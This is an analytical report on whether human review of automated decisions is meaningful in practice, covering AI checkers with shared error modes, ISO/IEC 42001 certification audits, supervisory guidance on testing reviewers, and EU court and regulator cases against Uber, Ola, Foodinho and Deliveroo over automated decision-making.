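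Human review of every complaint may be more realistic than it seems. At four minutes each, 45.3 million complaints would take about 3 million hours. That is half a year's work for roughly 3,450 people working seven hours a day for 125 days. The cost would be large, but some of the world's richest companies would share it. Google Search received another 17.8 million complaints but did not report their outcomes. Reviewing those would take about 1,360 more people.

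Users who lose their complaint can go to an independent dispute body. Maynard found that these bodies decided 7,770 cases in the same six months, 85.5% of them against the platform. Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, reports in *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026) that it received 43,000 disputes in the year to September 2026 and overturned about three-quarters of platforms' decisions in cases where it could review the content.

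The platforms often had an earlier chance to correct these decisions themselves. Their internal checks may have repeated the original mistakes, but the figures can't prove this because people with strong cases are probably more likely to keep contesting a decision.

Two recent cases under the DSA concern access to complaints systems, not automation, so neither settles how much human involvement Article 20(6) requires. In November 2026, the European Commission made commitments by Meta legally binding, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026). Meta has four months to make it easier for users to report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions. In November 2025, the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, opened an investigation that covers whether X's complaints system is easy to access.

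Platforms may also have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) don't rule out that even a platform's automated choice of what to show a user could be a decision under Article 22(1), particularly if it has serious consequences.

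### When the checker makes the same mistakes

Even where the law allows an AI checker, its value depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose a lender's system makes 200,000 decisions a day and gets 2% of them, or 4,000, wrong. A second AI model checks every decision and, if its mistakes are unrelated to the first system's, catches 90% of the errors. After the lender corrects those, 400 errors remain, or 0.2% of all decisions.

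But both models may misread the same foreign payslips or make the same wrong assumption about self-employed people. Suppose such shared weaknesses cause half of the errors. The checker then misses all 2,000 of these, as well as 10% of the other 2,000. This leaves 2,200 errors, or 1.1% of all decisions. In general:

error rate after checking = e × [s + (1 − s) × (1 − c)]

Here e is the first system's error rate, s is the share of errors that the checker always misses, and c is the share of the remaining errors that it catches. With e at 2% and c at 90%:

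| Errors the checker always misses | Error rate after checking | Wrong decisions left per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 400 |
| 10% | 0.38% | 760 |
| 25% | 0.65% | 1,300 |
| 50% | 1.1% | 2,200 |
| All | 2% | 4,000 |

Adding another checker with the same weaknesses hardly helps. If a third model misses the same half of the errors and also catches 90% of the rest, the error rate only falls from 1.1% to 1.01%. If all the models' failures were independent, it would fall from 0.2% to 0.02%. Agreement among three AI models may therefore be much weaker evidence than it seems.

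A lender also has to ask how the 90% figure was measured. If its staff planted the errors used in the test, they may have left out mistakes that both models make, because nobody had thought of them. The checker could then catch 90% of the planted errors but only 45% of real ones.

False alarms also limit the benefit. If the checker flags 2% of the 196,000 correct decisions, it produces 3,920 false alarms a day, nearly four times the number of cases ten reviewers can examine. If the lender instead lets the checker change decisions automatically, some of these false alarms will become new errors.

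The lender can reduce shared mistakes by giving the checker different information. A second model that reads only the first model's summary of a payslip can't detect that the summary is wrong, but one that compares the stated income with tax records might. Using a model from another developer may also help, though two developers can train their models on similar data. For simple facts, such as whether a total is correct, an ordinary calculation is a better check than either model.

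People can test for mistakes that both models make by deciding a random sample of the cases the checker passed themselves, without seeing either model's answer. If 1.1% of the passed answers are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 4% chance of containing no errors. If 0.2% are wrong, the chance is about 55%.

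## What ISO 42001 auditors and AI supervisors check

An organisation that says people review its AI system's decisions may have to prove it to an auditor it pays to certify it under ISO/IEC 42001, or to a public supervisor that enforces the AI Act or data protection law. Both rely heavily on the organisation's own records, which can be in very good order even when the review was only a formality.

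### How an organisation earns a certificate

Any organisation that provides or uses AI systems can adopt ISO/IEC 42001. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024) reproduces the international text without changes. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) doesn't issue certificates, so an organisation that wants one hires a certification body, usually a private company, to audit it.

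The organisation first sets the scope of its management system by deciding which activities and AI systems it covers. It then assesses the risks, including the consequences for individuals and society, and chooses controls to deal with them. It must compare these controls with the 38 reference controls in the standard's Annex A to check that it hasn't left out a necessary one. It lists the controls it needs in a statement of applicability and justifies what it included and excluded. Management must approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

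A lender might identify wrongful loan refusals as a risk and decide that staff will review every refusal. It could also do without human review if its risk assessment supports that, because ISO 42001 lets organisations design their own controls and doesn't require them to use all 38 that it lists.

The certification audit has two stages. In the first, the auditors mainly read documents and decide whether the organisation is ready for the second. In the second, they interview staff and sample records to see whether the organisation follows the standard and its own procedures. The organisation must correct any major failure before it gets the certificate, which normally lasts three years. The auditors return for a shorter surveillance visit at least once a year and do a full audit before renewal. A lender's applications could quadruple between visits, and human review that worked at the last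 visit may have become a formality by the next.

These rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, which covers certifying management systems in general. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including what their auditors need to know about AI.

### Where the standard mentions human reviewers

None of the 38 controls in ISO 42001 mentions human review or human oversight. Control A.9.4 comes closest in practice, because it requires an organisation to use an AI system according to its intended uses and accompanying documentation. If the provider's instructions require a person to confirm every output, a deployer that has adopted this control must follow them.

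Human oversight appears in Annex B, which gives guidance on applying the controls:

| Guidance | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| B.3.2, roles | Human oversight may need a defined role |
| B.4.6, human resources | The staff a system needs can include people in oversight roles |
| B.5.3, impact assessments | Consider documenting the oversight processes and tools that help avoid harm |
| B.6.1.3, development | Consider oversight requirements, especially if the system can affect people |
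| B.8.2, information for users | Users may need to know how and when to override the system |
| B.9.3, responsible use | Decide where to include meaningful human oversight, for example through reviewers with authority to override |

In ISO 42001's guidance, only B.9.3 describes human review of individual outputs, and it lists this as one option. Organisations also don't have to justify ignoring the guidance. For example, a lender must explain in its statement of applicability why it excluded a control, but not why it applied a control without human reviewers.

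The main clauses of the standard are more useful to an auditor who suspects token review. They require an organisation to provide the necessary resources, ensure that relevant staff are competent, and monitor whether its controls are effective. Under the guidance in B.4.2, an organisation that lacks the resources it needs should revise the system's design or its deployment requirements. A lender with too few reviewers should therefore change the system or the way it is used, instead of leaving the reviewers to cope.

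### How a certificate can survive hollow review

Suppose a certified lender's procedure says that a person reviews every refusal. Its ten reviewers now receive 10,000 refusals a day, which leaves about 25 seconds per refusal. The lender doesn't want to hire more people or lose its certificate.

The lender could remove the loan system from the certificate's scope. The certificate might then cover only a customer service chatbot, while the lender's website still calls the company "ISO/IEC 42001 certified". The standard lets an organisation set its own boundaries, although it has to consider legal requirements and the needs of the people affected. An auditor can ask for a list of all the lender's AI systems and ask why the riskiest one is outside the scope. The auditor usually can't force the lender to include it, but can make sure the certificate states the scope clearly. Customers who care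 about loan decisions need to read that statement.

The lender could also make the procedure match practice again by rewriting it to say that staff review refusals "where appropriate". This may be evasion, but a lender may also have good reasons to move from full review to sampling. To tell the difference, the auditor can compare the old and new procedures and ask for the risk assessment behind the change, because the standard requires a new assessment when something significant changes. If the lender had judged the risk of wrongful refusals acceptable only because a person checked every refusal, it should have reassessed that risk, and management should have accepted the increase. The auditor can also ask how the lender now complies with Article 22 of the GDPR, since its AI policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. But the auditor's opinion doesn't bind a regulator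 or a court.

The lender's easiest option is to leave the procedure alone and log 10,000 approvals a day. An auditor who picks 25 files will find 25 approvals. The standard defines effectiveness partly by whether "planned results are achieved", so whether the control counts as effective depends on how the lender described its purpose. The lender has achieved its planned result if that was only for every refusal to carry an approval, but it needs further evidence if the plan was for reviewers to correct wrongful refusals.

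A competent auditor would object if the purpose were only to count approvals. They could also compare the workload with the staff rota. Reviewing 10,000 refusals a day at four minutes each takes about 667 hours, and ten reviewers have 70 hours between them. The auditor could watch the reviewers at work, talk to them without their manager, and read any concerns they have reported through the channel described in control A.3.3. The best check is to have an expert decide some cases again without seeing the earlier result.

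ISO/IEC 42001 does not require a certification auditor to go this far. The auditor may have only a few days on site, and the lender pays the certification body and can choose another one next time. A certificate is therefore reasonable evidence that an organisation has a system for managing AI, but weak evidence that its reviewers catch errors.

### What supervisors recommend

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), says in a non-binding guide that high-risk uses usually require a person to validate each action, even when the volume is high. It does not particularly recommend reviewing actions afterwards, because harm to fundamental rights can be difficult to reverse. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't generally require anyone to review every output, so a deployer that relies on sampling might comply with the Act but not follow AESIA's advice.

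The same passage acknowledges that people often can't intervene in every action when there are very many, but the guide doesn't explain what a deployer should do then. In its two examples, a doctor checks each dose proposed for an insulin pump, and an official reviews families' applications for aid one by one. Neither example has more cases than the reviewer can handle.

AESIA is more helpful on testing reviewers. It suggests that providers build in a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces some wrong outputs so the deployer can see whether its staff notice them. For example, the insulin system might propose an unsuitable dose, which the doctor has to reject and correct. AESIA would allow this only in test environments, before the system goes live and as part of staff training, because in live use staff might miss a planted error and act on it.

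The guide also lists 32 kinds of document that can help show compliance. They include a manual that describes the forced error mode, but no record of how the reviewers performed when the deployer used it. A company could therefore compile all 32 even if its staff had missed every planted error.

The European Data Protection Supervisor warned in a 2025 paper on human oversight that many common assumptions about what overseers can do are too optimistic. The paper defines meaningful oversight as involvement that improves decisions, so an organisation that wants to meet this definition needs evidence about outcomes as well as procedures.

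In its audit toolkit, the ICO tells organisations to give reviewers a manageable caseload, and to document how they sample decisions, what accuracy they aim for and how much error they tolerate. It also recognises that reviewers can add errors, and calls for a way to re-examine decisions if one reviewer turns out to be unreliable. It suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation supplies deliberately misleading information, apparently to see whether the reviewer will disagree with the AI, but an organisation can meet the ICO's stated expectations without doing this.

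The ICO's work on recruitment shows why supervisors need to look at how employers use a tool as well as how it works. In November 2024, the ICO reported on its audits of companies that develop or supply AI recruitment tools, and made almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out candidates with certain protected characteristics, and others guessed people's gender or ethnicity from their names. In its March 2026 report, the ICO examined how employers use such tools. According to Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, many employers described their tools as decision support, but the ICO's evidence suggested there was often no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, and those with weaker practices may have stayed away, so the problem could be more common than the report suggests.

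### What the usual records can prove

Sprinto, which sells compliance software, lists the usual evidence of oversight for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, including training records, logs, and records of drills in which staff practise overrides or emergency stops. It advises linking these to the statement of applicability so that each important system has a "consistent, end-to-end oversight story". Consistent records make an audit easier, but a lender can produce them even if its human review is only a formality.

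| Evidence | What it can show | How an organisation can make it look better |
|---|---|---|
| Approval logs | Who approved a case, and when | Approve cases in batches but log them one by one |
| Training records | Who attended a course | Set a final test that nobody fails |
| Time per case | Whether reviewers had time to read the file | Leave files open on the screen |
| Override rate | How often reviewers change an output | Have reviewers change trivial details |
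| Planted errors | What share of known errors reviewers catch | Plant obvious errors, or warn the reviewers |

Logs are more informative if they show which documents a reviewer opened. A reviewer who approved a refusal without opening the applicant's payslip can't have checked the income. AESIA also recommends recording what the system proposed and what the person decided, so that an auditor can count the overrides independently.

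Time per case is hard to interpret if the auditor sees only the average. A reviewer could approve 95 cases in ten seconds each and leave five files open for 77 minutes each while at lunch or in meetings. The average for the 100 cases would be about four minutes, as the procedure requires. An auditor should therefore ask what share of cases took less time than anyone would need to read the file.

The override rate seems to measure what reviewers achieve, but it combines their skill with the AI's accuracy:

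override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × r

As before, e is the AI's error rate, c the share of errors that reviewers correct, and r the share of correct outputs that they reverse. Very different reviewers can have the same override rate. With 10,000 decisions, a rate of 0.5% could mean any of the following:

| What the reviewers do | AI's error rate | Errors before review | Overrides | Errors after review |
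|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch every error | 0.5% | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Catch a tenth of the errors | 5% | 500 | 50 | 450 |
| Reverse one decision in 200 at random | 2% | 200 | 50 | 248 |

(The table assumes that only the random reviewers ever reverse a correct decision.)

An auditor who sees 50 overrides can't tell whether the reviewers caught every error or missed another 450. A drop in the override rate from 2% to 0.5% in a year is also ambiguous, because the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading its output.

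The auditor can learn more by comparing reviewers. If the lender assigns cases at random, each reviewer should receive about the same share of errors. If one reviewer then overrides 3% of several thousand cases and another overrides 0.1%, at least one of them is doing the job badly. This test needs only the existing logs, but it fails if all the reviewers are equally careless, because their override rates will be similar.

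### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by adding cases with known errors to their work. If the lender plants 100 errors, perfect reviewers will find all of them, reviewers who catch a tenth will find about ten, and reviewers who reverse decisions at random will probably find one or none. A hundred planted errors are enough to tell these groups apart, but not to estimate a catch rate precisely. If reviewers find ten, their true catch rate could be anywhere between about 5% and 18%.

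The lender also has to include cases that it knows the AI decided correctly. Otherwise a reviewer who rejects everything gets full marks. Once it knows both c and r, it can estimate the AI's error rate from the override rate on real cases, o:

e = (o − r) ÷ (c − r)

Suppose the reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, wrongly reverse 2 of 1,000 correct decisions, and override 0.5% of real cases. The AI's error rate is then about 1%. Among 10,000 real decisions, the reviewers correct about 30 of 100 errors and add about 20 new ones, so their 50 overrides reduce the number of errors only from 100 to 90. The estimate is rough because it relies on only two wrongful reversals. Reviewing the 1,100 test cases at four minutes each takes about 73 hours, or about a day's work for all ten reviewers, which the lender could spread over several months.

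Where the lender runs the test also affects what it measures. In the test environment that AESIA recommends, reviewers know that someone is watching and have no queue of cases waiting, so the result doesn't show how well they review under a normal workload. Airports test their baggage screeners during normal work, using software that adds pictures of weapons to some X-ray images. A lender could also test during normal work by putting fictional applicants into the live queue and having its software stop the letters. If a letter still went out, no real applicant would be affected. AESIA's caution is more convincing for the insulin pump, where a planted error in a real patient's dose could do serious harm.

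An organisation can still cheat by planting absurd errors, such as a negative income, or by reusing the same fictional names until reviewers recognise them. The auditor can reduce this risk by writing the test cases, basing them on real mistakes that came to light through complaints, and keeping them secret. Even an honest test may overstate how well reviewers catch errors in normal work, because people look more carefully when errors are frequent or when they expect a test. The formula also assumes that planted errors are as easy to spot as real ones.

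Neither AESIA's guide nor the ICO's toolkit sets a minimum share of errors that human reviewers must catch. A single minimum for every use would make little sense, since missing 70% of errors might be tolerable for a tool that sorts post but not for one that sets insulin doses. An auditor can at least insist that the organisation choose its own minimum before it sees the results.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't prove compliance with the AI Act

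Even a well-audited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives no presumption of compliance with the AI Act, because only a harmonised standard does. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says the Commission first checks whether a standard accurately reflects the Act, then submits it for reference in the Official Journal. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* reported in February 2026 that the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, were considering whether to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 as a European standard. It adds that ISO/IEC 42001 is "not intended to be harmonised" under the AI Act, so adoption would not create a presumption.

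ISO/IEC 42001 also gives organisations too much discretion to serve this purpose. A company can exclude a control if it concludes from its own risk assessment that the control is unnecessary, whereas the provider of a high-risk system can't opt out of Article 14.

EN 18286 is the quality management standard designed for the EU AI Act. Naderi, Shahzad and Tirelli (2026) compare it with ISO/IEC 42001 in *EN 18286*, written for the certification body BSI. ISO/IEC 42001 concerns whether an organisation governs AI responsibly, while EN 18286 concerns whether a provider's quality management makes each of its AI systems comply with the Act, from design to retirement. EN 18286 adds a compliance strategy, requirements and tests for each system, monitoring after sale, and the reporting of serious incidents. A company certified to ISO/IEC 42001 already has much of what else EN 18286 requires, such as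 defined responsibilities and controlled documents.

Monitoring after sale could help expose token review. A provider that collects data from its customers might notice that one bank's staff haven't overridden the system in six months, and ask why.

The draft of EN 18286 failed to win enough support in a consultation that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July and announced its publication later that month in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, reports that the standard became applicable on 14 October, after the Official Journal published the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, so it is now a harmonised standard.

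A provider that follows EN 18286 still has to show by other means that people can effectively oversee its system. The standard supports Article 17 of the Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to have a quality management system. The contents list of the October 2025 draft, in CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), has no clause on human oversight, which a separate draft standard covers. An authority can also rebut the presumption of conformity with evidence that the provider's quality management falls short.

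Buyers should also be careful with certifiers' advice. One of BSI's slides wrongly says that any provider or deployer of a high-risk system in the EU will need a third-party conformity assessment. Article 43 of the Act lets providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems assess themselves, and it doesn't require deployers to have an assessment at all. A bank may therefore buy a credit-scoring system whose oversight measures no outsider has examined, and EN 18286 doesn't cover the bank's own reviewers.

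## What regulators and courts have punished

An auditor usually sees human review as the organisation presents it. A court or regulator that takes up a complaint can ask what a reviewer actually did in one person's case. Most of the European decisions so far concern drivers and food couriers, whose platforms use software to score them, assign them work and sometimes cut off their income. All the cases in this table rest on the GDPR:

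| What was missing | Company and year | What the software did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any human role in the decision | Uber, 2026 | Suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings | Fine of €824.99 million, under appeal |
| A person to turn to afterwards | Deliveroo, 2021; Foodinho, 2021 and 2024 | Scored couriers and assigned work | Fines of €2.5 million, €2.6 million and €5 million |
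| Real influence by the human reviewers | Uber, 2023 | Flagged drivers for fraud | Order to explain, then €584,000 for not complying |
| An explanation | Ola, 2021 and 2023 | Docked drivers' earnings and scored them for fraud | Orders to explain |
| An explanation | A financial company in Hamburg, 2025 | Refused credit cards | Fine of about €492,000 |
| An explanation | Dun & Bradstreet Austria, 2025 | Scored a customer's credit | EU ruling on what an explanation must contain |

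### Decisions with no human role

The largest penalty by far is the fine of about €825 million that the Dutch data protection authority imposed on Uber in August 2026. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts when it flagged possible fraud or when customers' ratings were too low. Drivers whose ratings stayed low could lose their accounts permanently, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The Dutch authority found that Uber had broken the ban in Article 22 and had not told drivers enough about the automated decisions. CNIL, the French regulator, worked on the case, and its *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention".

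Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber disagrees. The company said its policies include human reviews and let drivers dispute a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief, and that it never closed those accounts permanently without a human review. It also denied ever automating permanent closures for low ratings.

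Even on Uber's account, software could stop a driver's income before anyone had looked at the case. An employee might lift the suspension the next day, but the driver would already have lost a day's earnings. In its 2024 advice on selection tools, the Dutch authority had also distinguished between human review before and after a decision affects someone. A company therefore can't automate a harmful measure and rely on later review just because the measure is temporary.

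Uber also called the fine disproportionate, partly because it had deactivated only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out temporary suspensions and four of the five years in question, so it is a poor measure of how many drivers lost income. The fine is about 1.85% of Uber's 2025 turnover, less than half the legal maximum of 4%, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). Uber has stopped the practices and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

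Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted earlier but imposed much smaller fines. In 2021 it fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. Foodinho's "excellency system" scored couriers and allocated delivery slots by score, and an algorithm called Jarvis assigned orders, according to Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms*. GRC World Forums reports that Foodinho had no procedure for couriers to reach a person, give their side or contest a decision, even if the software had excluded them from work.

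The Garante fined Deliveroo's Italian company €2.5 million in July 2021. Like Foodinho, Deliveroo rated couriers and assigned work automatically, and it was not open enough about its algorithms, according to A&O Shearman's *Italian data protection supervisory authority fines two food delivery companies* (2021). Enforcement Tracker's *Deliveroo Italy s.r.l* lists Article 22(3) among the legal grounds, which was also a ground in the Foodinho case.

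Article 22(3) concerns the safeguards for lawful automation, so the Garante seems to have objected to the missing safeguards rather than the automation itself. Article 22 would probably have allowed Foodinho to let software score thousands of couriers if it had given anyone who objected access to a person.

The Garante inspected Foodinho again after a courier, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence in October 2022 while making a delivery. Glovo's system then sent him a message that his account had been deactivated. In the Garante's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), Foodinho explains that an employee had deactivated the account by hand so that nobody else could use it, and that the message was sent by mistake.

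Foodinho told the inspectors that deactivating an account always required manual work. When it suspected a courier of misuse, it suspended the account and sent an email giving the courier six days to reply. The operations team considered any reply, and if none came, Foodinho sent a second email to say the account was deactivated. Blocks for administrative reasons, such as undeposited cash, began with an automatic message, and staff became involved when the courier sent documents to have the block lifted.

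This time the fine was €5 million, and Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl* again lists Article 22(3) among the grounds. According to MLex's *Foodinho faces EUR5 million Italian GDPR fine* (2024), the violations also included tracking couriers' location outside working hours and using biometric data, so nobody can tell how much of the fine was for missing human intervention. In 2021 the Garante had given the company 60 days to make most of the changes it ordered, but the safeguards still fell short three years later.

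### Uber's reviewers in Krakow

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's ruling of 4 April 2023 is the clearest decision on symbolic review. Uber had deactivated the accounts of four drivers for alleged fraud. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber said that software first looked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules, and that two members of its risk team then made the final decision. Internal protocols required them to consider other facts as well as the software's findings.

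Uber told the Amsterdam District Court that a specialised team investigated each case thoroughly, according to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*. The court accepted this process in 2021. On paper, it is close to the EU guidelines' example of meaningful human involvement.

The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown how its employees influenced the decisions about three of the drivers, and it saw no sign that anyone had contacted those drivers. The employees worked in Krakow, while the drivers were based in Britain and Portugal. Worker Info Exchange's *Historic digital rights win for WIE and the ADCU over Uber* (2023), a statement by the group that brought the case, quotes the court's finding that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications and knowledge clear. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that there were no examples or figures for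 drivers the team had spoken to before deciding whether to close their accounts permanently.

The court concluded that Uber had not shown the human review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". The three decisions were therefore solely automated and breached Article 22. The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account, so the court found real human intervention plausible.

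An interview can give the reviewer information that the software lacks. For example, a driver suspected of taking a detour to raise the fare may be able to show that the usual road was closed. But an interview doesn't guarantee careful review, since the reviewer can listen and then follow the software anyway.

The ruling helps anyone challenging token human review, because the court did not expect the drivers to prove what happened in reviews they had not seen. Uber had to show that its reviewers influenced decisions, and a written protocol was not enough. Uber might have shown this with records of the files the reviewers opened, or with the share of fraud alerts they rejected and their reasons.

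The court ordered Uber to explain its decisions. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not complied and ordered it to pay €584,000 for that failure, plus €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). None of the fines in the table punished a company specifically for symbolic review, and the €825 million fine concerned decisions in which the Dutch authority found no human role.

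### The right to an explanation

A driver who doesn't know why their account was closed can hardly show that nobody reviewed the closure properly. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind automated decisions. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court ordered Ola to explain how it automatically docked drivers' earnings. Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) say this was the first time a Dutch court had recognised this right for a fully automated decision.

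On the same day that it ruled on the Krakow reviewers, the Court of Appeal also ruled that Ola had to disclose meaningful information about its "fraud probability scores" and earnings profiles, and that Uber had to disclose how it set pay and allocated rides. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) explains that companies must disclose the factors behind a decision and their relative weight, in enough detail for the person affected to understand the reasons. Both companies argued that this would expose trade secrets, but the court found it disproportionate to withhold everything, since they could disclose part of the information and still protect their secrets.

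In September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner fined a financial company about €492,000 for not adequately explaining automated credit card refusals to customers who asked about them. The company's software had refused several customers with good credit ratings. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company then cooperated and improved its procedures. The commissioner did not say that the company had to review every application by hand.

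In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled much of what an explanation of an automated decision must contain, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, and the customer wanted to know how the assessment was made.

Scholars had disagreed about whether Article 15(1)(h) covered only a general description of a system or also the reasons for a particular result. The Court required an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data to reach that result. Giving the person a complicated formula isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Telling them how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the authority or court, which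 then decides how much the person may see.

Details about how a decision was made can help people show that human review was a formality. If a lender says that an employee carefully considered a refusal, but its explanation states with certainty that the applicant would have got the loan with €200 more income a month, the employee probably had no real say. If the explanation lists only factors that the software used, the applicant can ask what the employee added. A judge who sees the system's threshold can check whether the lender refused everyone below it.

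The Amsterdam court held, however, that Article 15(1)(h) covers only solely automated decisions. If a company says that a person made the decision, the applicant may have to show that the human review was symbolic before getting the information that would prove it. Metikoš criticises this narrow reading and prefers that of the Austrian data protection authority, which in 2020 granted a request about a decision that was not fully automated.

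Article 86 of the AI Act partly closes this gap. It gives people a right to learn what role a high-risk system played in certain decisions that seriously affect them, whether or not a person was involved. But the right covers only high-risk systems, so its practical value will probably remain limited until the rules for those systems apply.

PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the Austrian authority found automated credit scoring indicators unlawful, and that two months later a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores. In August 2026, a Berlin court upheld an order against a solar company that ran automated credit checks before visiting customers.

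### The duty to make inquiries in English law

Under English public law, a court can quash a decision even when a person formally made it, if that official did not take reasonable steps to obtain the relevant information. The House of Lords held that decision-makers have this duty in the *Tameside* case of 1976, which concerned a minister's attempt to overrule a council on school reform.

With the Home Office's IPIC tool, for example, officials formally make the decisions, so the Home Office can argue that the rules on solely automated decisions don't apply. A migrant's lawyer could reply that the official still had to make adequate inquiries before accepting the tool's recommendation. If the records showed that the official never opened the file, that challenge could succeed whether or not the decision legally counted as automated.

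The duty might also extend to the tool itself. An official who relies on a risk score without knowing what it measures may lack relevant information, however long they spend on the file. A related case, *Bridges* (2020), lends this some support. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had breached their equality duty by not doing enough to find out whether their facial recognition software was biased. The police pointed out that an officer checked every match before anyone acted on it, but the court did not consider this sufficient because people also misidentify faces.

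Courts usually let officials decide how much to investigate, and intervene only if no reasonable official could have thought the inquiries adequate. The standard may be stricter where someone's liberty is at stake. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) discusses a recent immigration detention case which suggests that the Home Secretary sometimes has a more demanding duty of inquiry. One could argue that this duty extends to the use of a tool like IPIC, but the case didn't involve AI and so didn't decide that.

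Cornerstone Barristers' *Decision making machines uses and abuses of AI in public law* (2026) lists further possible grounds, including unlawful delegation, where software in effect takes a decision that the law gives to an official, and the "fettering" of discretion, where the official follows the software's recommendations as a rigid rule. These grounds fit token review well, but they generally don't help the customers of a private bank. A successful claimant usually gets a new decision, which may be the same as the old one, rather than compensation.

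### Infeasibility as a defence

None of these courts or authorities accepted infeasibility as a defence, but the companies don't appear to have raised it. Uber argued that people had reviewed its decisions, that ride allocation did not significantly affect drivers, and that its fine was too large for the number of drivers involved. Uber and Ola also cited trade secrets. Ola argued that the drivers were abusing their rights by requesting data with a union's support, but the court rejected that argument.

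A company that argued under Article 22 that proper human review was impossible would be admitting that no such review took place, which is much of what a complainant has to prove. The company would still have to qualify for one of the article's exceptions. A regulator might reduce the fine because the workload was impossible, but it could equally conclude that the company knew its review didn't work and carried on.

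The workloads in these cases were also manageable. Uber said it deactivated 126 European drivers for low ratings in 2021, or about one every three days. Foodinho's staff told the Garante that the company deactivated 6,369 accounts and blocked 53,861 in 2022, or about 25 deactivations and 215 blocks per working day. At four minutes each, one employee could review a day's deactivations in under two hours, and about two people could review the blocks. At €40 an hour, reviewing all the blocks would have cost roughly €144,000 a year, about 3% of the €5 million fine. Fair investigations of disputed cases would take longer, but would hardly be impossible.

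Human review would be much harder to apply to Uber's pay and ride allocation, because software has to choose a driver and set the pay within moments, so nobody could review each offer first. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that ride allocation did not affect drivers significantly. In 2023 the Court of Appeal held that Uber's pricing did, because it consisted of successive decisions that together determined what a driver could earn. By that reasoning, making a large number of small decisions can bring a system within Article 22 and also make human review impractical.

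A collective action in the Netherlands could now bring this problem before a court. Stichting WIE International's *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie* summarises the claim, which covers people who have driven for Uber in seven European countries since December 2020. According to the claim, Uber sets their pay and allocates rides without human intervention, and no exception allows this. The claim is for a court order to stop these practices and for compensation.

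Experts hired by the claimants estimate that 48% of the drivers in their Dutch data came to earn less per hour, losing an average of €7,508 a year. In the British data, two-thirds earned less, with an average loss of £5,337. These figures are preliminary and come from one side. If the court finds that Article 22 applies, Uber's best defence may be that automation is necessary for its contracts with drivers. It would then have to provide human intervention for each driver who objected, but not for each ride.

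### Why there are so few cases

People have to suspect that a decision was automated before they can complain about it. The Dutch authority found in a survey that nearly two in five residents didn't know they had a right to human intervention, according to PPC Land. The €825 million fine began with a complaint that a human rights organisation made for 171 French drivers. Drivers can compare experiences and turn to a union, while people refused by a bank rarely know one another. This may partly explain why so many of the cases concern platforms.

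The company also holds nearly all the evidence. Independent researchers can uncover some of it. For example, they analysed the Glovo app's network traffic and found that it shared couriers' data with undisclosed third parties. The Garante's investigation confirmed their findings, according to EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights*. But researchers can't tell from an app how long an employee in Krakow spent on a file.

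Freedom of information law can require public bodies to disclose information about the systems they use, but private companies have no such duty to the public. In *Hurfurt v ICO and DWP* (2026), according to Cornerstone Barristers' summary, a tribunal saw a strong public interest in disclosing information about a system used by the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, even though the system did not make fully automated decisions.

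A missing review is also easier for a regulator to prove than a bad one, so a company could reduce its risk of a fine by adding a reviewer who changes nothing. The Krakow ruling weakens this incentive because the company must show that its reviewers have real influence, but somebody still has to bring the case.

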